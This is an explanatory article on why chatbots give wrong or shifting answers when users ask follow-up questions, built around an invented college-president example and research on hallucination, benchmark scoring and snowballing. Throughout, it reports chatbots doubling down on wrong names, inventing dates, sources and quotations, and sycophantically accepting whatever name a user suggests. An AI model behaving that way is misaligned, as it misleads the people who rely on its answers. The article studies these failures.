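# Chatbots' Wrong and Changing Answers Under Follow-Up Questions, With a University President as the Example

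## How a question about a university president can go wrong

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text they receive. These chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, but they also give false answers in the same fluent, confident style. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Baylor University Libraries' *What is hallucination (in models like ChatGPT)?*, a help page for students, defines the term in much the same way and adds that an answer may sound very confident and still be wrong.

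A user who doubts an answer will usually ask again. The chatbot may then repeat a wrong answer with new support, correct it, switch to a different wrong answer, or abandon a right one. Researchers disagree about why. Some hold that the model guesses because it lacks the fact, some that its own earlier text constrains its later answers, and some that it defers to the user. Others see well-chosen follow-up questions as a way to expose and correct errors. The name of a university's president is a minor, unremarkable fact, which makes it convenient for comparing these views.

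### How a chatbot arrives at a name

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) that language models are "really just sort of designed to predict the next word". During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing it with more questions.

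The finished chatbot answers a question using its context, which is all the text of the conversation so far. The context generally opens with a system prompt, instructions that the chatbot's operator wrote in advance, and it includes the chatbot's own earlier answers as well as the user's messages. If the words so far are w₁ to wₙ, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), the probability of each possible next word given everything before it. The software picks a word, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation on the longer text. It produces a president's name the same way as any other words.

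A chatbot may pick its words partly by chance. In an invented example, a model gives one name a probability of 0.6, a second name 0.25 and a third 0.15. Software that always takes the most likely word will print the first name every time, but software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will print one of the other two 40% of the time. In NYU's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot is also offering bad results*, Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor, attributed early chatbots' errors to this "inherent uncertainty". Jonathan May, of the University of Southern California, saw its effect when he asked ChatGPT for books about William Henry Harrison, one of the more obscure American presidents. Nearly everything on the list was wrong, and when he repeated the exact request, he got a slightly different list. So a changed answer does not by itself show that anything the user wrote caused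 the change.

A model's training data also end at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The University of Michigan's *U-M GPT System Prompts*, a public page of the instructions the university writes for its chatbot, gives the cutoff as June 2024 for GPT-4.1, February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. The university had current prompts for all three in September 2026, so a student who picked GPT-4.1 from the menu then was asking a model whose training data had ended more than two years earlier.

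A model may still answer questions about things that postdate its training data. Little (2023), in *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, describes asking ChatGPT several times to summarise a book he published in October 2022, when the model's training texts ran only through 2021. In January 2023, it gave him a surprisingly detailed description. In later weeks, it replied that it had no information about such a book. On 23 March, it again produced a summary and discussed the book's themes with him.

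Many chatbots can now search the web, which, when it works, gives them access to information from after their training cutoff. The software sends out a query and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's context before the model writes its answer. The answer then depends on which pages came up, how old they were, and whether the model took the right name from them. Search did not eliminate errors in its first commercial versions. NYU reported that testers found Microsoft's Bing, which joined ChatGPT to a search engine, about as prone to error as Google's rival product.

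### Why the president's name is a good test

A university has one president at a time, and its website gives the name. A grader can therefore mark the answer without the judgement that marking a book summary would require.

The answer also changes, sometimes quickly. WXYZ's *University of Michigan welcomes new president Cybele Raver* counts five presidential transitions at Michigan since 2022. Santa Ono stepped down in May 2025 and Domenico Grasso took over. In January 2026 the regents, who govern the university, chose Kent Syverud to succeed him in July. Syverud withdrew in April after being diagnosed with brain cancer, according to CBS News' *University of Michigan regents confirm C. Cybele Raver as university's next president* (2026), and the regents restarted their search. They confirmed Raver on 1 September, and she began work on 1 December, as CBS News' *Michigan says new president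 will make hiring AD, assessing football program top* reports.

Models with different training cutoffs could make different mistakes about the same office. GPT-4.1's data end while Ono was still president. GPT-5.6 Sol's data end in February 2026, after the announcement that Syverud would take office in July but before he withdrew. In the autumn of 2026, a model with that cutoff and no outside information might well name Syverud, who never held the post. Claude Opus 5's data could include his withdrawal, but not the choice of Raver, which the university announced in August.

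To deal with this problem, Michigan staff add the president's name to the system prompt by hand, so that it is in the context before the user types anything. The GPT-4.1 prompt of 3 July 2025 has no line about a president, but the 20 November version does. These prompts go out of date too. On 18 June 2026, about two months after Syverud withdrew, the prompts for two Claude models still described him as the incoming president, while that day's GPT-5.5 prompt did not mention him. The University of Michigan page contains only the instructions, not the models' answers.

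A chatbot may also confuse the president with people whose names and titles appear near the president's. *Dr. Monte E. Perez Named Interim East Los Angeles College President* (Hidalgo, 2024) announces an appointment in the Los Angeles Community College District, which runs nine colleges. Within a few paragraphs, it mentions an interim president of the college, an interim chancellor of the district who had been the college's president until then, and a president of the district's board of trustees. Perez had also been president of two other colleges. A person who knows how such institutions work can easily tell these roles apart, helped by facts such as that the college's president reports to the chancellor, which an East Los Angeles College job advertisement states. A program that relies on which words tend to occur together could return any of several names that appear near the word "president".

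The test's one weakness is that a user who asked for "the new president" between 1 September and 1 December 2026 might have meant either Michigan's president or its president-elect. A fair trial has to specify a date and ask who was president on that date.

### The example of Alder Falls College

Alder Falls College and the people in this example are invented. Ruth Okafor has been the college's president since July 2025. Her predecessor, Daniel Marsh, served from 2014 to 2025. Helen Price is the provost, the officer in charge of academic affairs. If a user asks a chatbot, "Who is the president of Alder Falls College?", the right answer is Ruth Okafor, but the chatbot could answer incorrectly in at least three ways.

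"Daniel Marsh" is an outdated answer that was correct for eleven years. A model with a cutoff before July 2025 would have had nothing in its training data to favor another name. A later cutoff makes the error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the data would include only a few months of text about President Okafor and more than a decade of text about President Marsh.

"Helen Price" is a confused answer, which puts a real member of the invented college in the wrong office. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about a real institution when Creighton University interviewed it for *What an AI thinks about Creighton*. It said the university was named after John A. Creighton. The university illustrated the piece with a picture of an AI apologising to Edward Creighton for getting the history wrong.

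"Thomas Whitfield" is made up. Nobody of that name has ever worked at Alder Falls; it merely sounds like a college president's name. Mind Matters describes a similar recent case, summarising a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article. Ben Fritz, an editor at the newspaper, asked several advanced models whom he was married to. Their answers included a tennis influencer, a woman in Iowa and a writer he had never met. He did not name the models, so the anecdote doesn't show how common the fault is or which products have it.

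All three wrong answers about Alder Falls are hallucinations when a language model presents them as fact. They look alike on the screen but differ in how easily a user could catch them. A search for Daniel Marsh soon turns up news of his departure, and one for Helen Price turns up her actual title. A search for Thomas Whitfield at Alder Falls finds nothing, which the user may blame on a poor search.

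A chatbot's answers would be more useful if their tone reflected how reliable they were. The match between a model's confidence and how often it is right is called calibration. If a well-calibrated model gave a hundred answers at 80 per cent confidence, about eighty would be correct. When a model names Okafor and Whitfield with equal assurance, the user cannot tell from its tone which name is more likely to be right.

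### The follow-up questions

Suppose the chatbot's first answer is Daniel Marsh. The user repeats the question and gets the same answer. The user then writes, "Are you sure?", and the chatbot apologizes and names Helen Price. The user half remembers another name and writes, "I thought it was Thomas Whitfield." The chatbot agrees that it is Whitfield. When the user asks for the date of his appointment and a source, the chatbot gives the year 2019 and the title of a press release that does not exist. Finally, the user pastes in the college's announcement from July 2025, and the chatbot names Ruth Okafor.

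This conversation is made up, and a real chatbot might respond differently at any step. It contains five kinds of follow-up, and each adds something different to the context.

| Kind of follow-up | In the example | What it adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral re-ask | "Who is the president of Alder Falls College?" | The question again, with no suggestion that the first answer was wrong |
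| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" | Doubt or disagreement, with no evidence and no other answer |
| Named alternative | "I thought it was Thomas Whitfield." | A specific different answer, which may be true or false |
| Request for details or a source | "When did he take office, and where can I read about it?" | A demand for more text about the answer already given |
| Evidence | The text of the announcement of July 2025 | Material that bears on who holds the office |

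The neutral re-ask needs to be paired with asking the same question in a fresh conversation, because in the original chat the name Daniel Marsh is already in the context and can influence the next answer. A fresh conversation is a new chat in which the model cannot see its earlier answers. Some chatbots carry notes from one chat to the next, and a new chat is not fresh in this sense if that feature is on. If the model names Marsh every time in the old chat but only half the time in fresh ones, its earlier answer is probably part of the reason it repeats the name.

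Some real follow-ups fit under more than one heading. "The website says it's Ruth Okafor" combines a named alternative with a claim of evidence, which a chatbot without web search cannot check. Genuine evidence can also mislead. If a user pastes in the 2014 announcement of Marsh's appointment, the document is real but supports the wrong name, and only its date reveals the problem.

Two of these follow-ups appear in Little's exchanges with ChatGPT, which concerned his own books and not a president. He asked for quotations on one of his themes, and ChatGPT gave him five with page numbers. None was in the book, and one was cited to page 97, though the book has only 68 pages. When he asked about reviews of another of his books, ChatGPT described three fictitious ones, attributing them to real, relevant journals and to well-respected scholars who would have been natural reviewers. He then wrote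 that none of them existed, a bare challenge, and the chatbot apologized and advised him to search academic databases. The exchanges date from March 2023 and involve an early model, so they don't show how often this happens now. They do show that asking for supporting detail can produce inventions more convincing than the first answer, because a page number or a journal title looks like something that somebody has checked.

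### What can happen to the answer

After a follow-up, the second answer stands in one of six relations to the first.

| First answer | After the follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Okafor | Ruth Okafor | Right answer kept |
| Ruth Okafor | Daniel Marsh | Harmful change |
| Daniel Marsh | Ruth Okafor | Helpful change |
| Daniel Marsh | Daniel Marsh | Wrong answer kept |
| Daniel Marsh | Helen Price | One wrong name swapped for another |
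| Any name | "I don't know" | Abstention |

A change after a follow-up is harmful if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and helpful if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. A chatbot can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Abstaining leaves the user worse off if it replaces the correct name, Ruth Okafor, but better off if it replaces a wrong one, such as Thomas Whitfield.

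Doubling down, the worst form of the fourth outcome, is when the chatbot keeps a wrong answer after the user challenges it. The chatbot often invents new support for the answer, such as an appointment date for a president who does not exist. Keeping Marsh after a neutral re-ask is not doubling down, because the user has not challenged the answer.

A chatbot may replace one wrong name with another, which is easy to overlook and makes it harder to judge how often the chatbot "corrects itself". In an invented trial with 100 colleges, a chatbot names 60 presidents correctly, and the tester then writes "Are you sure?" in every conversation. Of the 60 right answers, 45 stay the same and 15 become wrong. Of the 40 wrong answers, 10 become right, 20 change to a different wrong name and 10 stay the same. The chatbot has changed 45 answers, presumably apologizing for most of them, but has corrected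 only 10, so counting apologies would overstate how often it corrects itself. It now has 60 − 15 + 10 = 55 right answers, five fewer than before the follow-up. The rates in actual experiments vary a good deal with the model and the kind of follow-up.

These outcomes describe what happened to the answer but not why. The most disputed cause is sycophancy, agreeing with a claim because the user made it rather than because the evidence favours it. If the user suggests Ruth Okafor and the chatbot drops Daniel Marsh for her, the change is helpful, but the chatbot may have accepted the suggestion without considering whether it was true. A tester can find out more by suggesting Thomas Whitfield in a separate conversation. If the chatbot accepts Whitfield as readily as Okafor, it is only repeating the user's opinion, and its agreement is not evidence that the user is right.

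### The chatbot at East Los Angeles College

*California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*, an investigation by The Markup and CalMatters, describes a March 2026 test of the chatbot at East Los Angeles College (ELAC), which enrols about 38,000 students (Burke, 2026). Reporters asked, "Who is the current president of ELAC?" The chatbot named Alberto Román.

Román was a former president who had left to become interim chancellor of the whole district. Monte Perez replaced him as interim president in November 2024. The district later made Román's new post permanent, and Perez also became permanent president, MyNewsLA reports. The Markup puts Román's departure in 2025, but the district's announcement of Perez's appointment is dated 7 November 2024. The chatbot's answer was therefore about sixteen months out of date at the time of the test.

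In the terms of the Alder Falls example, this is a Daniel Marsh answer. It probably came from an entry that nobody had updated, though it could be mistaken for a language model's hallucination. Betsy Regalado, an associate vice chancellor of the district, told The Markup that the chatbot relied on a library of frequently asked questions that staff maintained by hand and reviewed at least once or twice a year. On that schedule, staff should have reviewed the library at least once since Román left. The case is therefore not evidence of how a language model behaves when it lacks a fact.

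It also isn't evidence about follow-ups, since the report describes none on this question. "Are you sure?" probably isn't in the library of a system of this kind, and when a question is missing, Regalado said, people "don't get an answer or they won't get an accurate answer". Changes in wording can still alter the reply for reasons unrelated to doubt or persuasion. At Fresno City College, whose chatbot came from the same supplier, a student got correct information about free food on campus only when she made a typing error, and the reporters got the same result in repeated tests.

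The Los Angeles district planned to move its colleges, as early as late spring 2026, to a system that uses generative AI to compose answers from college websites and other sites. Santa Monica College had already switched to a chatbot with ChatGPT built in, which reads the college's website, and it answered most of the reporters' questions correctly. Esau Tovar, the college's dean of enrolment services, said that accuracy depends on how current and complete the website is. An old page can still give such a chatbot a former president's name, and the model can now also confuse the president with the provost or supply a name that appears on no page.

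## The view that the model guesses because it lacks the fact

If a chatbot names Thomas Whitfield as president of the invented Alder Falls College, the simplest explanation is that it had no reliable information about the college and guessed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students in a hard exam who write a plausible answer because a blank earns no marks. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

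They show mathematically why the first stage of training leaves a model that makes false statements, even if all its training text was true. They attribute the failure of later training to remove these statements to incentives, since most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), keeps both arguments and adds experiments.

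### Generating an answer and recognising one

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. The result is called a base model. A base model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues ask what happens to a model that predicts well.

They compare two tasks. One is to produce a valid answer, and the other is to look at a proposed answer and decide whether it is valid. For the second task they imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sit this test. If there are |E| possible false statements, the model counts as calling a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. They then prove that

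error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

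The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model puts one above the threshold, it generates that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The other way to fail is to put true statements below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the region below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. The true statements there account for only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each, and the rest is on false statements.

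If the training text never mentions a college, and its president could have any of a thousand plausible names, no classifier can do better than chance. The misclassification rate is one half. Doubling it gives one, and the correction to subtract, |V|/|E|, is only 2/999, since there are two valid replies (the right name and "I don't know") and 999 wrong names. A base model that has learned to supply a name in such places will therefore almost always supply a wrong one.

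### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the facts that a training collection lacks, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many there are. It uses the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) used this method in an earlier form of the theorem, which had no questions or abstentions.

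If a model reads 10,000 statements about who is president of which small college, and 2,000 of them are the only statement about their college, then a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about its college. So roughly 20% of new questions will concern a college the model has never read about, if each college comes up in questions as often as it does in the statements. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

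This doesn't mean that the model forgets facts it saw once. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* even constructs a model that memorises every fact it has seen and errs only on the others. The proof relies mainly on the fact that training can't depend on an answer that never appeared. The right answers to the unseen questions might as well be chosen after training has ended, when no training method could help.

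The theorem has several conditions. Every statement in the training data is true. Each question has one right answer, which somebody has in effect drawn at random from the plausible ones, so that no pattern connects one college's president with another's. There is one way to write each answer, the questions follow the same distribution as in training, and the model is calibrated in the weak sense above. With N training examples, the bound then holds with at least 99% probability:

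error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term matters for a narrow subject. With 10,000 statements it is 0.90, which wipes out a share of 0.20 and leaves no guarantee at all. With a million it is 0.12, and with a hundred million about 0.015. These constants are cautious, and a separate bound in the supplement puts the unseen share within 0.11 of the estimate for 10,000 statements. So "at least about 20%" is a reasonable estimate for college presidents alone, but the theorem proves it only for far larger collections of facts.

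It is also doubtful that 20% of college presidents appear only once in the training data, since colleges publicise them in press releases, on staff pages and in graduation programmes. Kalai and colleagues face the same difficulty with books and articles, which models have often made up even though authors and publishers mention real ones in many places. They attribute those errors to another cause in their framework, poor representation, meaning that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. A chatbot might name Whitfield for that reason even if Okafor's name appeared in its training data several times. In that case, the chatbot would lack the fact only in the sense that it couldn't retrieve it reliably.

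### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Much of the training after pretraining is meant to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues think it only partly succeeds because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model is 30% sure of Whitfield, its expected score is 0.3 points for naming him and 0 for abstaining, so it does better to name him. The same holds at 1% if it has no better candidate.

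They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 and naming Whitfield has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.)

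| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 30% sure of Whitfield | Expected score if 80% sure of Okafor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its guidelines suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors but a 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination.

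Scoring models only by accuracy can hide how often they give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024. O4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

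When the researchers told both models that only right answers earned credit and that they should always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Its right answers increased by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, so it was right on perhaps one in ten of the questions it had previously declined. This is good evidence that the same model can either guess or abstain depending on what its instructions reward. It also suggests that the model had some sign of which answers were weak, but that needs separate evidence.

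### A missing fact and an outdated one

The guessing view explains the answer "Whitfield" better than the answer "Daniel Marsh." Marsh is the former president, and his name may appear in most of the training text about the college, so a model could reasonably be 90% sure of him. At t = 0.75, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, its expected score for answering would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. It would therefore answer and lose 3 points. Penalties for errors discourage guesses that a model has reason to doubt, but the training text may give it no reason to doubt Marsh.

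The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes one right answer that stays the same. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the questions it later receives, among their additional causes of error. A change of officeholder after the training cutoff looks like an example.

Chatbots that can search the web for a missing fact don't always do so. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), written at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, discusses a test by the magazine Wired. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired called this expected behaviour, because the training data of the version it tested ended in September 2024.

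The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the attack, and the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. CJR blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so automatic routing systems use a question's wording and context to predict whether it needs fresh information, and the companies don't disclose how. One question asked on two occasions is weak evidence, and more news coverage was available the second time. Still, the cutoff can't be the whole explanation if the chatbot could get around it by searching. Nothing in the question "Who is the president of Alder Falls College?" suggests a recent event, and a routing system could easily classify it as answerable from old data.

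Perplexity's chatbot went further in Wired's test, telling the user that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that any such claims probably came from misinformation. A user who had watched Ruth Okafor's inauguration and got a similar reply might start to doubt a correct memory. Such a denial can result from old data alone, and it has the same confident tone as doubling down, though it differs in that it comes in the first answer.

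### How often current models answer wrongly or abstain

The best figures for what models know come from tests that don't let them use search. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers in its answer key and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers, all at Google, reported a top score of 55.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is an F1, an average (the harmonic mean) of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

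An F1 score doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. A model that attempts every question and gets about 56% right and 44% wrong scores 55.6. One that attempts 70% of them gets the same score with 47% of all questions right and 23% wrong. The score also rewards some guessing. An extra guess raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, here about 28%, so the 30% guess at Whitfield would still raise it slightly.

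*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises errors more heavily. Its 6,000 expert-level questions cover subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The test's index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus was first at 4.8.

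Scores have since risen a great deal. GPT-6 Astra led the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, in September 2026 with an index of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. The wrong-answer figures in the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and penalised scores, so each may be off by a point. The last column contains abstentions and, for AA-Omniscience, a few partly correct answers.

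| Model | Test and date | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA, February 2026 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA, February 2026 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA, February 2026 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA, February 2026 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

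The SimpleQA rows come from Kalai and colleagues, who ran the models at their default settings. The other rows come from Artificial Analysis. The two tests use different questions and instructions, so their rows aren't comparable. Both favour hard questions, so a chatbot probably does better than this when asked about the president of a well-known university.

Claude Fable 5.1's score shows that the newest models have improved mostly by learning more facts. Claude 4.1 Opus, an older model from the same company, got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 31 points more right but only about 7 points fewer wrong. When it doesn't get the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with roughly 49% for the older model. So it lacks fewer facts, but when it lacks one it is more likely to guess, despite instructions not to. Abstaining itself is easy.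 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, gives wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it doesn't get right, the lowest rate of any model, and a program that only printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

Chatbots make different errors when they can search the web. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news from six BBC regional services. The chatbots got 1,497 of 12,600 answers wrong, or about 12%, and the best system was right 95.6% of the time. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page, and in another 33% it found a page on the same topic with different facts. When it found the right page, it nearly always answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer options, which a question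 about a president's name normally lacks.

The models did worse when the researchers changed one detail of a question to make it false. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, while Grok 4 still got 70% right. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. An example of such a question is a student asking when "President Whitfield" took office, if Whitfield was never president.

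### Objections and replies

The theorem is about base models, but the public uses chatbots that developers have trained further, which changes how a model's probabilities relate to the truth. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. The bound therefore doesn't predict how often ChatGPT will name the wrong president. Kalai and colleagues agree, and they argue against the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point about models that abstain. The theorem does explain why developers start from a model that guesses.

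A more serious doubt is whether the way tests are scored affects how chatbots are trained. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". That work proves that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, which is almost obvious, but it does not prove that this scoring is why chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, as well as to advertise their models.

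Their 2026 experiment supports part of that reply. They had each of the first four models in the table answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would reject this fix. But the experiment changed only the prompts and the procedure. It did not compare a model trained under right-or-wrong scoring with a matching one trained under penalties, which would settle the matter.

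Some developers also appear to look beyond accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains on most SimpleQA questions and so scores below o4-mini on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's technical report, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in its general model ranking. These examples weaken the claim that models are always in "test-taking" mode, but they fit the milder claim that scoring encourages developers to build models that guess and that some developers resist. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI in 2025, and it is convenient for a developer to place much of the blame on the field's shared tests. This makes the missing experiment more desirable, but it isn't grounds for rejecting the argument.

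Stating the scoring rule doesn't stop the guessing either. In the same experiment, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error. All four models scored below zero with those penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. Years of right-or-wrong tests might have reinforced guessing too strongly for one sentence of instructions to undo. The models' estimates of how likely they are to be right might also be inaccurate, in which case better incentives would help only if training improved those estimates too. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A student who wants a name for an email and a journalist who will print it may type the same words, though a wrong answer would do the journalist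 more harm.

### Guessing and the follow-up question

Guessing explains some changed answers. In the earlier example, where the model draws among three names with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, two fresh conversations will produce different names about 56% of the time (1 − 0.36 − 0.0625 − 0.0225), even without pushback from the user. Kalai's three birthdays seem to fit this pattern. Guessing can also explain invented supporting details. If a user asks when Whitfield took office, the model has no date to recall, so it guesses a plausible year.

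This view explains much less about what happens within a single conversation. A follow-up is just more context, so the mathematics could treat the whole conversation as one long question, but it gives no reason for the answer to move in a particular direction. If the model guessed Whitfield at 30%, the theory doesn't explain why it would repeat his name ten times in a row in the same chat when fresh chats produce other names. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain harmful changes either. Suppose a model names Ruth Okafor in nine fresh conversations out of ten, then switches to Marsh when the user writes "Are you sure?" The challenge contains no information about Alder Falls. Under right-or-wrong scoring, replacing a name that is 90% likely to be right with one that is at most 10% likely loses at least 0.8 expected points, so the incentive to guess can't account for the switch.

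## The view that the model is held to what it has already said

Another explanation for repeated wrong answers is that a chatbot's earlier replies stay in the context and influence everything it writes next. Once the model has written "The president of Alder Falls College is Thomas Whitfield," the wrong answer persists partly because it is already there, regardless of what the training data contained about the invented college.

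Researchers often call this snowballing, a term from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). In that paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues argued that a model can over-commit to an early mistake and then make more mistakes that it would otherwise avoid.

### How one name shapes the text after it

A news story that names a college president in its first line usually repeats the name later, with dates and details that fit that person. A model trained to predict such stories learns this pattern. Once "Whitfield" is in the context, the model assigns a higher probability to "Whitfield" in later sentences and to phrases that often surround a president's name, such as "took office in". A year normally follows that phrase, so the model guesses one, say 2019. With 2019 in the context, the model is then more likely to mention a press release dated 2019 than one dated 2016.

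Suppose, as an invented example, that the model has a 0.3 probability of naming Whitfield when it sees only the question, but a 0.95 probability when it also sees that it has already named him. If a user asked the question in ten fresh conversations, the model would name Whitfield in all ten about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If the model had already answered Whitfield and the user neutrally repeated the question ten times in the same conversation, it would name him all ten times about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A user who took those repetitions for independent confirmations would be badly misled.

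A model is pretrained on text that people wrote, but in use it builds on its own output, mistakes included. Zhang and colleagues think this mismatch, called exposure bias, is the likely cause of snowballing. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the effect in terms of learned associations between strings of words, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with the false continuation.

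In the Alder Falls conversation, the mechanism explains why the chatbot repeated Daniel Marsh's name and why it invented a date and a press release that supported Whitfield. Marsh was president in 2019, and the chatbot had named him a few messages earlier, but the invented details only had to be consistent with Whitfield. The mechanism explains the two changes of name in between less well.

### False claims that a model can recognise on their own

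If a model invents support for a wrong answer only because it lacks knowledge, it should accept the same false support when it meets it in a fresh conversation. If the wrong answer drew the support out of it, the model might reject the support once the answer is out of sight. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, where the right answer was always yes;
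- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, where it was always no;
- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of twelve flights, where it was also always no.

These questions take several steps to work out, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. Yet GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time. The explanation came afterwards and had to be consistent with that answer. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and added that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677.

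The researchers extracted the false claims from each wrong answer and put them to the same model separately.

| Question set | ChatGPT's wrong answers | False support it recognised | GPT-4's wrong answers | False support it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 37% | 374 | 93% |
| Senators | 153 | 64% | 435 | 74% |
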